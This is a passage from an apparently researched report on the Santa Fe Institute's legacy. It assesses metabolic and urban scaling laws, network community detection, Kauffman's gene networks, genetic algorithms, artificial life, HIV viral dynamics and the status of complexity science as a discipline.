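Birds fit the surface law and clearly do not fit Kleiber's, and small mammals follow the same pattern. For mammals as a whole, the standard test rejected both exponents. Dodds and colleagues did not want to replace one law with the other. They suspected that no single power described mammals, and they asked biologists to treat 2/3 as the default until the data ruled it out. (They also thanked West for hosting visits to Los Alamos and the institute, which were part of their introduction to the subject.)

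West and Brown replied that the critics had left out certain species and used unusual statistics, and that equally good choices gave 3/4. They relied most on *The predominance of quarter-power scaling in biology* (Savage, Gillooly and colleagues, 2004), a review of many studies that covered plants and cold-blooded animals as well as mammals. The average exponent for biological rates was 0.749, with a standard error of 0.007, which rules out 2/3 as the average. But the average could be 3/4 even if birds follow 2/3 and large mammals something steeper, so it does not show that every group follows the same law.

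Their argument from heart rate is better. A mammal's heart rate falls as *M*^(−1/4), while the volume of each beat is proportional to *M*, so blood flow must rise as *M*^(3/4). Anyone who prefers 2/3 has to explain why blood flow would scale differently from the body's needs. The surface law also does not explain cold-blooded animals well. They do not need to control heat loss as mammals do, yet many groups of them scale at about 3/4 too.

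### Objections to the mechanism

Even a correct exponent would not prove that blood vessels cause it. In 2004 the biologists Jan Kozłowski and Marek Konarzewski argued that the model was internally inconsistent. They reasoned that if capillaries are the same in animals of every size, each one feeds a fixed amount of tissue, so the number of capillaries must increase in proportion to body mass. Blood volume would then increase faster than body mass. In their example, blood makes up 6% of the mass of a 1.1 kg animal and 53% of the mass of a 690 kg one.

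Brown, West and Enquist (2005), in *Yes, West, Brown and Enquist's model of allometric scaling*, answered that capillaries stay the same size but each one feeds more tissue in a larger animal, in proportion to *M*^(1/4). This is why the cells of large animals have to use less energy. Brown and colleagues recalculated the example on this assumption and got an exponent of 3/4. This resolves the contradiction about blood volume but leaves a question about the first step of the derivation, which makes the volume a vessel serves proportional to the cube of its length. A mouse's capillary is as long as an elephant's but serves less tissue, so this rule can hold within each animal only if its constant changes from one animal to the next.

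Dodds and colleagues disputed the second step. When they did the energy calculation for pulsing blood, the equations required vessel walls with negative thickness, and a reasonable correction gave an exponent of 6/7. West and Brown replied that their critics had minimised the wrong quantity, because it included effects that do not waste energy and left out reflections where vessels branch, which do waste energy.

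A third objection is that not all capillaries deliver oxygen at once in a resting animal, so it is unclear why their number should limit it. Supply ought to matter most when the animal is running as fast as it can, but the reported exponent for the maximum metabolic rate is about 0.88. Brown and colleagues suggested that an animal at full effort maximises its performance rather than saving energy, and admitted that the question was open.

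The most damaging result came from Van Savage, a former member of the team who had led the 2004 review. In *Sizing Up Allometric Scaling Theory*, Savage, Deeds and Fontana (2008) calculated what the 1997 model predicts for animals of real sizes and found that it gives an exponent of exactly 3/4 only for an infinitely large animal. In the model, about the last 24 branchings before the capillaries are of the small-vessel kind, and these make up nearly all of a shrew's network but a smaller part of a whale's. Across the size range of real mammals, the model therefore predicts an exponent of 0.81, which is further from Kleiber's 3/4 than the 0.71 that Dodds and colleagues measured.

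The model also predicts that the slope is steep among small mammals and flattens towards 3/4 among large ones, but in the data the slope gets steeper with size. In 2005 West and Brown had counted the odd results for small mammals among the theory's successful predictions, but Savage's calculation made them evidence against it. Savage and colleagues also agreed with Dodds that the original paper had assumed a constant branching ratio without deriving it. They still defended the general approach of explaining metabolism by supply networks, and thought that many of its critics had misunderstood it.

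### The curve of 2010 and the search since then

In 2010 Tom Kolokotrones and the same three researchers settled much of the dispute over the data. They found in *Scaling up the curvature of mammalian metabolism* that the line for mammals bends upwards on logarithmic axes, and that a quadratic curve accounts for more of the variation than a straight line. Both camps could therefore be right about their own animals, because a study of mostly small mammals gives an exponent of about 2/3 and one with more large mammals gives about 3/4.

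Kolokotrones and colleagues proposed a version of the network model that curves in the same direction as the data. But they adjusted it after seeing the curve, so the match is weaker support than a successful prediction would have been, and there are other explanations. *The relationship between body mass and field metabolic rate*, which covers animals living in the wild, found an average exponent of about 2/3 for mammals over a similar range of sizes. It favours the idea that how fast animals can lose heat limits how much energy they use. Water carries heat away faster than air, so aquatic mammals can burn more energy without overheating. The largest mammals are whales, so this could raise the top end of the curve even if the arteries played no part.

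Most specialists no longer look for a single metabolic scaling exponent. Glazier (2022), in *Variable metabolic scaling breaks the law*, cites hundreds of studies in which the exponent varies systematically, and describes a move towards theories in which evolution adjusts it within limits set by physics. *Dinosaur Metabolism and the Allometry of Maximum Growth Rate* concluded that recent evidence cast grave doubt on the network theory. Other researchers have kept the theory but dropped its idealised geometry. *Branching principles of animal and plant networks* used measurements of real vessels, which often split unevenly, and found that accounting for this raises the predicted exponents.

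The regularity holds, but more loosely than Kleiber's law states. Larger animals use less energy per kilogram, and the exponent usually lies between 2/3 and 1. The 1997 mechanism has not held up as a precise model of mammals, but researchers still use its framework more than twenty years later, so it meets this report's standard as a method.

There is also good evidence that the body's supply lines limit how fast its cells use energy. West and Brown report that cells from mammals of different sizes, which use energy at different rates in the body, converge on the same rate after many generations in a dish with plenty of food. The rates of bird liver cells partly converged within hours. These experiments support a supply limit but don't favour a particular exponent, because the cells would converge whether metabolic rate scaled with body mass to the power of 2/3 or 3/4.

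### Cities as scaled-up versions of one another

West then tried the same approach on cities, with the physicist Luís Bettencourt and others. Their 2007 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (*PNAS*) reported that measures of wealth and invention grew faster than population, with exponents above 1, such as 1.12 for total wages in American cities and 1.27 for new patents. It also reported that infrastructure grew more slowly than population, with exponents below 1, such as 0.83 for road surface in Germany. If these exponents held exactly, a city with ten times the people would have about 13 times the wages and 7 times the road surface. In 2010 Bettencourt and West wrote that size was the main determinant of most characteristics of a city, and that history, geography and design were secondary.

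Cosma Shalizi, who listed the institute as one of his affiliations, disagreed in *Scaling and Hierarchy in Urban Economies* (2011). He reanalysed the economic output of 366 American metropolitan areas in 2006 and got the same exponent, 1.12, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.10 to 1.15. Population seemed to explain 96% of the variation in output.

But most of that figure is arithmetic. Chicago produces more than Peoria mainly because more people live there. Shalizi calculated that if output per head had nothing at all to do with size, population would still explain 94% of the variation in total output. He therefore looked at output per head, where a real effect of size would have to show:

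| Method of predicting a city's output per head | Variation explained | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Same figure for every city | 0% | 30% |
| Power law in population | 24% | 26% |
| Best smooth curve in population | 29% | 25% |
| Population and four industries | 39% | 24% |

A city's size barely helps predict its output per head. The richest area per head was around Bridgeport in Connecticut, a centre for hedge funds, followed by Silicon Valley, and neither is among the largest. Other curves, including one that levels off for big cities, fitted about as well as the power law. When Shalizi generated artificial cities from the levelling-off curve and fitted a power law to their total output, he again got an exponent of 1.12, with 96% of the variation explained.

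The last row of the table uses the share of each city's output that comes from information technology, finance, professional services and company management, and covers only the 133 cities with complete figures. Once Shalizi took account of these industries, the effect of population disappeared. This fits an old idea in economic geography, the hierarchy of central places. A surgeon takes years to train and needs many patients, so surgeons gather in cities that serve a wide region, and the most specialised services gather in the largest cities. On this view, New York is rich because it provides services to the rest of the country, and a smaller city such as Peoria would not become as rich just by growing.

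*The hypothesis of urban scaling* (2013) responds that explaining a city's income by its industries is redundant, because larger cities contain the industries of smaller ones and add others, so the mix of industries is part of what size brings. Shalizi had already considered this argument and thought it implausible that extra people would automatically change what a city does. He is surely right about a sudden influx. It is less clear that he is right over several decades, because people move to cities with specialist jobs and specialist firms move to cities with many people. Figures for a single year cannot separate the effect of size on industries from the effect of industries on size.

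Shalizi's reanalysis still shows that larger American cities produced more per head on average, because its interval for the exponent, 1.10 to 1.15, excludes 1. Economists had long expected this because firms in related industries benefit from being near one another, but they had no reason to expect a power law. Shalizi had no access to the data on patents, crime and infrastructure, so he could say only that the same arithmetic applied to them.

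### Where does a city end?

The exponent can also depend on whom researchers count as living in a city. Suppose a town has 10,000 people, a city has a million, and everyone adds £40,000 a year to output where they work. If another 250,000 people commute to the city from outside its official boundary, the city's output includes their work but its population leaves them out. The city then appears to produce £50,000 per head, and the exponent between the two places is about 1.05. If the boundary takes in the commuters' homes, the exponent is exactly 1.

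In a 2015 paper, Elsa Arcaute and colleagues tested how much this matters in England and Wales. They varied the minimum population density and the share of commuters needed to count a district as part of a city, which gave them thousands of alternative maps. Most measures grew in proportion to population on every map. The exponents of the other measures changed considerably from one map to another. This is a serious problem for the claim that the exponents are universal, since a universal exponent shouldn't depend on where a city's boundary is drawn. The American figures may be less affected by this problem, because the official metropolitan areas are based on commuting, but they cover only one country, and Shalizi allowed that scaling might hold elsewhere.

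Work on urban scaling continues. In *Nested economies of scale in global city mass*, for example, Huang and Lu (2025) look for economies of scale in the physical mass of cities around the world. Large cities will probably continue to be more productive, as they were before 2007. But neither the universal exponents nor any mechanism behind them has as much support as the link between metabolism and body size, which is itself loose.

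### Cells, companies and cities in 2026

In March 2026 West and six colleagues published in *PNAS* a comparison of much more varied systems. Vicky Chuqiao Yang of the MIT Sloan School of Management, a former fellow of the institute, led the work with James Holehouse, a mathematical biologist at Santa Fe. They asked how the number of different functions in a system, such as kinds of protein in a bacterium or kinds of job in a company, grows with the system's size. According to GlobeNewswire (2026), the team had data on microbes, American federal agencies, companies, universities and metropolitan areas.

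Almost all of these followed what linguists call Heaps' law, in which new words appear less and less often as a text gets longer. If the exponent were 0.5, a company would need four times the staff to have twice as many kinds of job. Growing organisations mostly hire more people for existing jobs, and the most common jobs grow fastest. The team also built one mathematical model to account for both the similarities and the differences between systems.

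The pattern may reveal less about cells and companies than it seems to. *Scaling Laws for Function Diversity and Specialization* (2022), the preprint of the paper, notes that Heaps' law follows mathematically from Zipf's law, under which a few types are very common and most are rare. Random draws from such a mixture turn up new types less and less often, whether the types are words, proteins or occupations. As with Horgan's bell curves, systems can share a statistical pattern without sharing a cause. The model will be more convincing if it predicts how a particular kind of organisation changes as it grows, and other teams have had only about six months since publication to test it.

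Cities were the exception. Their range of functions grows quickly while they are small and more slowly as they get larger, in a way that does not fit Heaps' law. The team suggested that this may be because cities have a fundamentally different structure and goals.

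## Which other ideas from the institute are still in use?

Some narrower work by people at the Santa Fe Institute has lasted better than the scaling laws, which drew the most attention. Software firms find groups in networks with a score that two of its researchers devised, and a mathematician who ran its immunology meetings contributed to doctors' understanding of HIV. Two older programmes, Stuart Kauffman's model of genes and John Holland and Christopher Langton's work on computer evolution, left useful tools, though their boldest claims failed or stalled.

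### Who writes papers with whom

Mark Newman's study of scientific coauthorship was an early success. Sociologists had mapped friendships through interviews, which rarely covered more than a few hundred people and let each person decide who counted as an acquaintance. Newman's *The structure of scientific collaboration networks* used publication records instead, linking two scientists if they had written a paper together between 1995 and 1999. Its largest database covered two million biomedical papers by more than a million people. A grant from Intel to the institute helped pay for the work.

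In most fields, co-authorship linked 80 to 90% of scientists into one network. Two people who shared a co-author usually had at least a 30% chance of having written together too, though in biomedicine the figure was only 7%. The chains of co-authors between scientists were short, averaging from 4.0 steps in high-energy physics to 9.7 in computer science. Newman wrote that a typical pair was about six steps apart, like the "six degrees" of folklore, but his averages vary too much between fields for six to be a special number.

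Defining a link as co-authorship works badly for very large teams. One physics paper had 1,681 authors, who cannot all have known one another, and papers like it gave the average high-energy physicist 173 collaborators in five years. The definition is reasonable for most fields. Co-authorship networks are now a common way to study how scientists work together.

### Finding the groups in a network

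Newman then worked with Michelle Girvan, a physicist at Cornell and the institute, on how to find groups within a network. Older methods built groups up from the strongest ties and often left out people on the margins. Girvan and Newman's *Community structure in social and biological networks* (2001) presented a method that instead looks for the links between groups and cuts them.

Suppose A, B and C all know one another, and so do D, E and F, but the only connection between the two groups is that C knows D. Girvan and Newman defined a link's betweenness as the number of shortest routes between pairs of people that run along it.

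| Link | Shortest routes along it |
|---|---|
| C–D | 9 |
| A–C, B–C, D–E, D–F | 4 each |
| A–B, E–F | 1 each |

C–D scores 9 because each of the three people on one side needs it to reach each of the three on the other. The method has four steps:

1. Calculate the betweenness of every link.
2. Remove the link with the highest score.
3. Calculate the scores again.
4. Repeat from step 2 until no links remain.

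Here the first cut separates the trios. The third step is essential. If two links join a pair of groups, most of the shortest routes may use only one of them, so the other gets a low score. Without a fresh count, the method might break up the groups before it removed the second link.

The cutting continues until everyone is alone, so the researcher needs a way to choose a stage. Newman and Girvan, in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*, proposed a score called modularity. It is the share of links that fall inside groups, minus the share expected if links were random but each person kept the same number of them. In the example, six of the seven links, or 0.86, lie inside the trios. Half would be expected there at random, so the modularity is 0.36. Splitting A off from B and C lowers it to 0.17, and leaving everyone in one group gives zero, so the two trios are the best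 division.

The method did well on networks whose groups were already known. In the 1970s the anthropologist Wayne Zachary had recorded friendships among 34 members of a karate club, which later split in two after a quarrel. From the friendships alone, the method put all but one member on the right side. On artificial networks of 128 points in four groups, it sorted the points almost perfectly as long as no more than six of each point's 16 links led outside its group.

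Girvan and Newman also tried their method on the institute. They linked 271 scientists, residents of 1999 and 2000 and their co-authors, and analysed the largest connected set of 118. It divided into four groups, mainly by discipline. Three worked on statistical physics, ecology and the structure of RNA, and the fourth combined economists with people who studied traffic, because both used agent-based models. Girvan and Newman thought groups like the fourth might be a mark of truly interdisciplinary work, and perhaps peculiar to centres like theirs, but they did not map an ordinary university for comparison.

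### What replaced the method

The method was slow. Doubling the size of a typical network made the calculation take about eight times as long, and in 2003 a desktop computer could handle networks of about 10,000 points. The survey *Community detection in graphs* (2009) still called it the most popular algorithm, but faster ones were already replacing it. Most of these search directly for the division with the highest modularity, without the cutting.

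The best known of these, the Louvain algorithm of 2008, starts with every point in its own group. It moves points one at a time to whichever group raises the score most, then treats each group as a single point and repeats the process. Traag, Waltman and van Eck (2018) found in *From Louvain to Leiden* that it could produce groups whose parts had no connection inside the group, because it can move away a point that had linked them. In their tests, up to 16% of groups had this fault. Their Leiden algorithm adds a step that can split a group before the next round, and they proved that its groups are always connected.

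The Leiden algorithm is heavily used. It had more than 7,000 citations by June 2026, according to *Maintaining Leiden Communities in Large Dynamic Graphs* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2026). Microsoft uses it in GraphRAG, a system that groups related material so that a language model can look it up. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, uses it to detect anomalies in networks of 100 million points. However, its results vary between runs. In *Core-based Hierarchies for Efficient GraphRAG* (2026), ten runs on the same data produced similar groups, but the material retrieved for the language model overlapped by only 73% on average.

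Modularity can miss small groups in large networks. In *Resolution limit in community detection*, Fortunato and Barthélemy give the example of a ring of 30 groups, each with five members who all know one another and a single link to the next group. Treating the groups separately scores 0.876, but merging them in pairs scores higher, at 0.888, even though the 30 groups are distinct. Whether a circle of friends counts as a group can therefore depend on how many strangers are in the data.

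*20 years of network community detection* (Fortunato and Newman, 2022) describes alternatives to modularity, including statistical models that find the groups most likely to have produced the observed links, and InfoMap, which finds groups by following an imaginary random walker, who tends to linger inside them. Like modularity, some of the statistical models miss small groups, and mathematicians have proved that when groups are faint enough, no algorithm can find them. Modularity is still the usual choice. *Cluster Attention for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) uses a rival score to avoid missing small groups, but calls modularity the more widely used of the two.

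Few people would now use Girvan and Newman's original procedure on a large network, but the question they posed and the score they invented easily meet this report's standard for a durable result. *Two Decades of Network Science as seen through the co-authorship network* (2019) treats their first paper as one of three from which modern network science grew.

### Kauffman's networks of genes

Kauffman published his model in 1969, fifteen years before the institute was founded, and continued to develop it there. He wanted to know why a human body has only a few hundred kinds of cell when almost every cell carries the same thousands of genes. In the model, each of N genes is either on or off and is controlled by K genes. A computer chooses the controlling genes at random and gives each gene a random rule for turning on or off at the next step. All the genes then update at the same time.

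A network with N = 3 and K = 2 is small enough to work out by hand. Let A turn on if B or C is on, B only if A and C are both on, and C only if A and B are both on. With 1 for on and 0 for off, and the genes in the order A, B, C, the eight possible states change like this:

| State now | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next state | 000 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 000 | 110 | 101 | 111 |

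Wherever the network starts, it ends in one of three stable patterns, called attractors. Five starting states end with all genes off (000). The state with all genes on (111) does not change, and 101 and 110 alternate forever. Kauffman proposed that each type of cell is an attractor of the same genetic network, so a liver cell and a nerve cell would be different attractors, just as 000 and 111 are here.

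Kauffman ran larger networks with K = 2, which lie on the border between frozen and chaotic behaviour, and found that the number of attractors grew as the square root of N. Biologists then thought that humans had about 100,000 genes. The square root of that is 316, and textbooks listed roughly 250 types of human cell, so the rough match looked like a law of biology that needed no natural selection. According to Horgan, Kauffman suggested that such order might have guided evolution more than selection had, and that his simulations could lead to the discovery of a new fundamental force. Murray Gell-Mann replied that nobody needed a new force, because ordinary physics already allows order to grow in places like the Earth.

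Kauffman found a square root because he sampled too few states. He started each network from at most 200 random states and counted the attractors it reached. But many attractors are like the state 111 in the example, which no other state leads to, and in a large network a random start almost never lands on one. In *The Number of Attractors in Kauffman Networks*, Samuelsson and Troein (2003) repeated the simulations with different numbers of starts. With 100 starts, they got Kauffman's square root almost exactly, and with more starts the count rose faster as the networks grew.

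They also proved this without simulation, by calculating the average number of attractors of each length. The number that repeat every two steps grows as the cube root of N, the number that repeat every four steps grows in proportion to N, and the number that repeat every seven steps grows as N³. The power keeps increasing with the length, so the total eventually outgrows any fixed power of N, including the square root. By then, Kauffman and Joshua Socolar had revised Kauffman's rule to faster than linear growth, according to *Insights from number theory into the critical Kauffman model with connectivity one* (2023).

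The exact rate for K = 2 is still unknown. For the simpler case of K = 1, Fink and Sheldon (2023) proved in *Number of attractors in the critical Kauffman model is exponential* that the average number of attractors grows as about 1.21 to the power of N, so adding 100 genes multiplies it by roughly 200 million. Most of this average comes from rare networks with enormous numbers of attractors, and a typical network has far fewer than the average.

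So the match with the number of cell types was a coincidence, and it is less close now that biologists put the number of human genes at about 20,000, whose square root is 141. The idea that a cell type is an attractor has held up better. In 2005 Sui Huang and colleagues used two different chemicals to turn the same human cells into a kind of white blood cell. The activity of thousands of genes changed along different paths and then converged, as it should if the final state is an attractor. The same year Konstantin Klemm and Stefan Bornholdt found that few of the model's attractors survive if genes switch at slightly different moments, as real genes do. A cell would probably never settle into most of the attractors that disproved Kauffman's rule.

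Biologists still use Boolean networks, which are models with on–off parts, but they now usually take the wiring and rules from experiments on a particular organism. Fink and Sheldon recommend networks with random wiring and rules as a baseline for showing how a real network differs from one with no design, which is a worthwhile use but a much more modest one than describing a new force of nature.

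### Genetic algorithms

The genetic algorithm, which bred the rules in the edge-of-chaos experiments and the artificial stock market, is older than the institute. Holland developed it at Michigan and published his book on it in 1975. He believed its strength came from combining building blocks. Crossing a solution that has a good beginning with one that has a good end could produce a solution with both in one step, while a method that makes one small change at a time would have to find each part separately.

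In the early 1990s Melanie Mitchell, Stephanie Forrest and Holland designed a problem to demonstrate the strength of genetic algorithms. The program had to find a row of 64 ones, and it got credit for each completed block of eight. They compared the genetic algorithm with a very simple program that flips one random digit at a time and keeps the change unless the score falls. The simple program needed about 6,000 attempts on average, and the genetic algorithm needed about 61,000. When one row in the genetic algorithm completed a block early, its descendants took over the population and brought its wrong digits with them, which wiped out good blocks that other rows had found.

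In 1995, David Wolpert and William Macready, working at the institute, proved that every search method that never repeats an attempt does equally well when averaged over all possible problems. The theorem matters less in practice than it sounds, because real problems are a small and orderly selection of the possible ones. But it means that a method can outperform others on one kind of problem only if it suits that kind of problem.

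Genetic algorithms are still used as one tool among many. Engineers use them where they can score a design but have no formula for improving it. In 2006, NASA flew three small satellites with an antenna that an evolutionary program had designed, which looked like a bent paper clip. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) used language models to propose changes to computer programs and created new versions from those that scored best.

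### Artificial life

Langton's programme was more ambitious. He organised the first workshop on artificial life at Los Alamos in 1987, and held that programs which organise themselves, feed, reproduce and evolve would really be alive, a view Horgan calls "strong a-life". Langton also expected the field to teach biologists things that they could never learn from natural organisms alone. His claim about life is hard to test because it depends on how life is defined. Even Kauffman told Horgan that he sometimes could not tell artificial life research about the world from "really neat computer games". Langton suggested that science might become more like poetry.

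His second promise has come partly true. In 2003 Richard Lenski, Charles Ofria and colleagues used Avida, a world of self-copying programs begun at Caltech, to study how complex abilities evolve. Programs that could do logical calculations received more computing time and so reproduced faster. In 23 of 50 populations some programs evolved the ability to do the hardest calculation, always by way of simpler ones. When simpler calculations weren't rewarded, none of 50 populations evolved it. These results don't depend on whether the programs are alive. Darwin had argued that complex organs evolve through useful intermediate stages, and biologists could replay that process in Avida with a complete record of every ancestor.

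The programme's most practical product at the institute was Swarm, free software that Langton's group released in the 1990s for building agent-based models. Few people use it now, but later toolkits such as Repast and MASON followed its design.

### How fast HIV multiplies

The institute's strongest link with practical medicine is Alan Perelson, a mathematical biologist at Los Alamos. In the early 1990s, doctors knew that a person infected with HIV could seem well for ten years while the amount of virus in the blood hardly changed. Many took this to mean that the virus was doing little. But the amount would also stay steady if the body cleared the virus as fast as new virus was produced, and measuring a steady amount couldn't show how fast this was happening.

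David Ho, at the Aaron Diamond AIDS Research Center in New York, gave 20 patients ritonavir, a new drug that prevents infected cells from making working virus. Perelson and Avidan Neumann analysed the results and found that the amount of virus in the blood fell by half about every two days. Because the level had been steady before treatment, the virus must have been multiplying as fast as it was being cleared. *Nature* published this in January 1995 alongside a paper by George Shaw's group in Alabama, which had found nearly the same rate.

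The two-day figure combined two processes, the removal of virus from the blood and the death of the cells that make it. Perelson, Ho and colleagues separated them in *Science* in 1996. Let *V* be the amount of virus and *T* the number of infected cells. In a simplified version of their equations, infected cells die at a rate δ per day, each produces *p* virus particles a day, and the body clears virus at a rate *c*:

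- change in infected cells per day = new infections − δ*T*
- change in virus per day = *pT* − *cV*

After the drug stops new infections, the number of infected cells falls steadily. These cells still release virus particles, though defective ones, so the total amount of virus hardly falls at first and then drops along a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The slope of the line gives δ, the rate at which infected cells die, and the length of the delay gives *c*, the rate at which the virus is cleared. To measure the delay, the team took blood from five patients every few hours for the first two days. They estimated that half the infected cells die in 1.6 days and half the virus disappears in about six hours.

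Daily virus production can be calculated from the amount of virus in the body and its half-life. A patient with 200,000 virus particles per millilitre in 15 litres of body fluid carries 3 billion. Because the virus has a half-life of six hours, the body clears nearly three times that number each day, so infected cells must make 8 or 9 billion new particles a day to keep the level steady. The team's average for its patients was about 10 billion. Later experiments found that the virus disappears even faster, so these figures were too low.

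Single drugs kept failing because HIV often makes errors when it copies its genes. Any particular change to one letter occurs about once in 100,000 copies. At 10 billion copies a day, a virus with the one change it needs to resist a drug appears about 100,000 times. If a patient takes two drugs that require different changes, a virus with both appears about once a day. With three drugs, a virus with all three changes would take more than 250 years to appear. Real cases are more complicated, because one change can cause resistance to more than one drug, patients miss doses, and most particles never infect a cell. But the argument for giving three drugs at once was strong and easy to explain to doctors.

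Trials of three-drug treatment succeeded in 1996, and the American death rate from HIV fell by nearly half the following year. The drugs deserve most of the credit, and researchers were already testing combinations before the papers appeared. The calculations added a reason to expect that three drugs would hold the virus down. They also supported early treatment, which Ho argued for in 1995 under the slogan "hit early, hard". Doctors retreated from early treatment when the side effects of the first combinations became clear. They returned to it after a large trial in 2015 found that it more than halved serious illness and death.

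In 1997 the same team estimated that two to three years of complete suppression might clear the virus from the body, provided that no infected cells were hidden elsewhere. Other researchers soon found infected resting immune cells, whose number halves only about every 44 months. At that rate eradication would take more than 60 years, so the forecast failed and patients have to continue taking the drugs. Perelson's method is nonetheless well established, and researchers have since applied it to hepatitis C and the virus that causes Covid-19.

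The institute's part in this was indirect. Perelson organised a workshop on theoretical immunology there in 1987, with proceedings that filled two volumes of the institute's book series, and he led its immunology programme while employed at Los Alamos. The meetings brought together researchers from a small, scattered field. But Perelson had been modelling the immune system at Los Alamos since the 1970s, and the patients, blood samples and drug all came from elsewhere.

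## Did complexity science become a discipline, and how much of the work is the institute's own?

George Cowan said in 1984 that the subjects taking shape at the founding workshops might in time become new disciplines. About thirty years later, Fabrizio Li Vigni studied whether complexity science had become one. He visited a dozen laboratories, read through the Santa Fe Institute's archives and Bulletin, and held 198 interviews with 170 people in Europe and the United States. The interviewees included 115 complexity scientists, as well as administrators, journalists and policymakers. He concentrated on the Santa Fe Institute and the Parisian Complex Systems Institute, the hub of a large French community.

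### What a discipline needs

Li Vigni takes his definition from the sociology of work. A discipline trains its own newcomers and gives them qualifications that employers ask for, so it can keep its jobs for its own people. To do this it needs degrees, journals, societies and posts. Complexity science had obtained only some of them:

| What a discipline needs | What Li Vigni found |
|---|---|
| Doctorates | He names three programmes, and only one, in Lisbon, seems to cover the institute's main theories and tools |
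| Master's degrees | Rather more, but most concentrate on a few techniques |
| Textbooks | Many introductions, few handbooks |
| A journal | Members of the institute started *Complexity*, but researchers preferred specialist journals with more prestige |
| A society and conferences | A European society and a long series of conferences, beginning in 2004 |
| Posts | No profession of its own, so its researchers look for jobs in physics, ecology or geography |

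Only six of the 115 scientists still wanted a separate discipline. Five of the six were what Li Vigni calls scientific entrepreneurs, who found institutes and raise money for the field. He concludes that the Santa Fe Institute failed to establish complexity science as a discipline. That is hard to dispute by his definition, but the definition is demanding. Li Vigni acknowledges that his own field, the social study of science and technology, also has few departments and degrees, and that employers hire its students as sociologists, anthropologists or historians.

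Li Vigni prefers to call complexity science a "scientific platform", a meeting place where people from different specialities share tools, a loosely defined label and sometimes a funding application, then go back to their own fields better equipped. Many of them are in a minority in those fields. Geographers who build mathematical models, for example, face colleagues who think such models leave out everything important. Public health officials were at first reluctant to treat physicists who forecast epidemics as equals, though some of the physicists gained acceptance as their forecasts succeeded. The platform gives such people allies but does not replace their profession. One French geographer told him that complexity was a "totem" that brought people together.

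### Sixty institutes

The founders' best evidence of success is the number of institutes that imitated theirs. Working from an approximate list on Stephen Wolfram's blog, Li Vigni counts a couple of complexity institutes in 1980, more than ten in 1994, twenty in 2001, forty in 2005 and sixty in 2010. He links the boom of the early 2000s to the popularity of network theory. He says the number then levelled off and has probably begun to fall. The fall is less certain, because Wolfram published his list in 2012 and Li Vigni relies for later years on a quick internet search, which found several centres that no longer seemed active.

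Some of the new institutes had direct links with Santa Fe. In his 2025 article, Li Vigni reports that Michel Morvan, who directed the Lyon institute, was an external professor at Santa Fe from 2004 to 2013. Paul Bourgine followed the Santa Fe Institute's work from the start, failed to set up a French equivalent in the 1990s, and later founded the Paris institute. In the early 2000s, Santa Fe took its summer school to Eastern Europe, Asia and South America, which indirectly led to new institutes there.

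But the Santa Fe Institute can fairly claim only some of the sixty, because many are not copies of it. The New England Complex Systems Institute, which opened in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 1996, adopted both Santa Fe's methods and its reliance on private money. The Paris and Lyon institutes claim the Santa Fe tradition but are mainly publicly funded. A centre at the Illinois Institute of Technology in Chicago works closely with experimenters, which Santa Fe never managed in-house. Some universities use "complex systems" mainly as a convenient name for a mixed department. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for the Physics of Complex Systems in Dresden use the term in a sense that physicists adopted in the 1970s, and they often know little about Santa Fe or dismiss it.

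At Vienna's Complexity Science Hub, public money has recently supplied some of what Li Vigni found missing. The hub is celebrating its tenth anniversary this year (Complexity Science Hub, 2026), and its members include Austrian universities and the federal chamber of commerce (Complexity Science Hub, *About us*). The database of FFG, Austria's research funding agency, shows a seven-year grant to the hub under a programme named "Complexity Science", ending in August 2026 (*Building Critical Mass at the Complexity Science Hub Vienna*, 2025). According to an encyclopedia entry, *Complexity Science Hub Vienna*, the hub set up a doctoral programme with nine university partners in 2024.

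Even so, the scientists there do not seem to see themselves as members of a new discipline. Feliciangeli (2026) interviewed a small number of them for *Living in Complexity*, a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, and none called themselves complexity scientists. Some felt that the field was becoming more established, and mentioned its master's degrees, journals and funding. They agreed more about what was wrong with the traditional disciplines than about what complexity science was.

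### Careers after the institute

Complexity science has few posts of its own, so its young researchers compete for posts in other fields. Li Vigni found that a complexity institute could shelter unconventional scientists for a while, but that they risked trouble finding a permanent job afterwards. For instance, a physicist who has spent three years modelling elections may have to convince a physics department that the work counts as physics. The risk matters at Santa Fe because most of the resident scientists are postdoctoral fellows.

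The "complexity" label can do harm. A biophysicist in Cologne told Li Vigni about a team that considered putting the word in a project's title and decided it was "too oversold". Funding, however, gave researchers a reason to use the label. The European Commission spent more than €100 million on complex systems research between 2004 and 2015, and one of its officials said that some applicants claimed to have ideas from the field when they had none. This probably worsened the field's reputation for the applicants who did have such ideas.

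The size of the risk is unknown. Li Vigni does not count how many former fellows found permanent jobs, and most of the scientists he interviewed were still in research. Some fellows do well, such as Vicky Chuqiao Yang, who moved from Santa Fe to MIT's business school. Job prospects are also poor in ordinary departments. In *The Genealogy of Complexity*, a page of notes on his website, Cosma Shalizi points out that a professor who supervises one doctoral student at a time, for five years each, trains six in a thirty-year career, while the number of professorships grows far more slowly. A fair test would follow everyone the institute offered a fellowship and compare the jobs of those who accepted and those who declined ten years later.

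### Was a platform the better outcome?

The founders wanted to escape the boundaries between departments, so a new department with its own boundaries would have fit that aim poorly. A platform can also supply methods to other fields without having to defend a field of its own. On this view, complexity science does best when its ideas become so common in other fields that their origin is forgotten.

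The network scientist Petter Holme writes in *Surviving the complexity winter* (2024) that the traditional disciplines have absorbed many of complexity science's core ideas from the 1990s. A management scholar told him that the edge of chaos and similar ideas were now in the textbooks, so people in management saw no need to look to complexity science for new ones. This example is worrying because an idea can spread to other fields without the criticism that specialists have made of it. In 1993, Melanie Mitchell and her colleagues failed to reproduce the best-known experiment behind the edge of chaos.

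Holme calls the field's present state a winter, though he expects a spring. He worries that complexity scientists will present their work as artificial intelligence and that their field will disappear into it. He also complains that his colleagues called the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics a prize for AI, although he thinks the work of its winners, John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton, also belongs to the tradition of complexity science. Researchers who share only a platform have little reason to claim such successes for a common field.

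The field still has an active conference and digest. The Conference on Complex Systems' *Program* (2026) covers 9 to 16 October and opens with two days for young researchers, including a talk on communicating across disciplines and a panel on "CVs of failures". The first short talk of the main conference is about moral judgement in large language models, the sort of topic Holme has in mind. The Complex Systems Society, which represents the field internationally, hosts a long-running digest of new work. In July 2026 the digest recommended Musser's *Risky Business* (2026), an article on how funders and scientists favour safe topics over new ideas.

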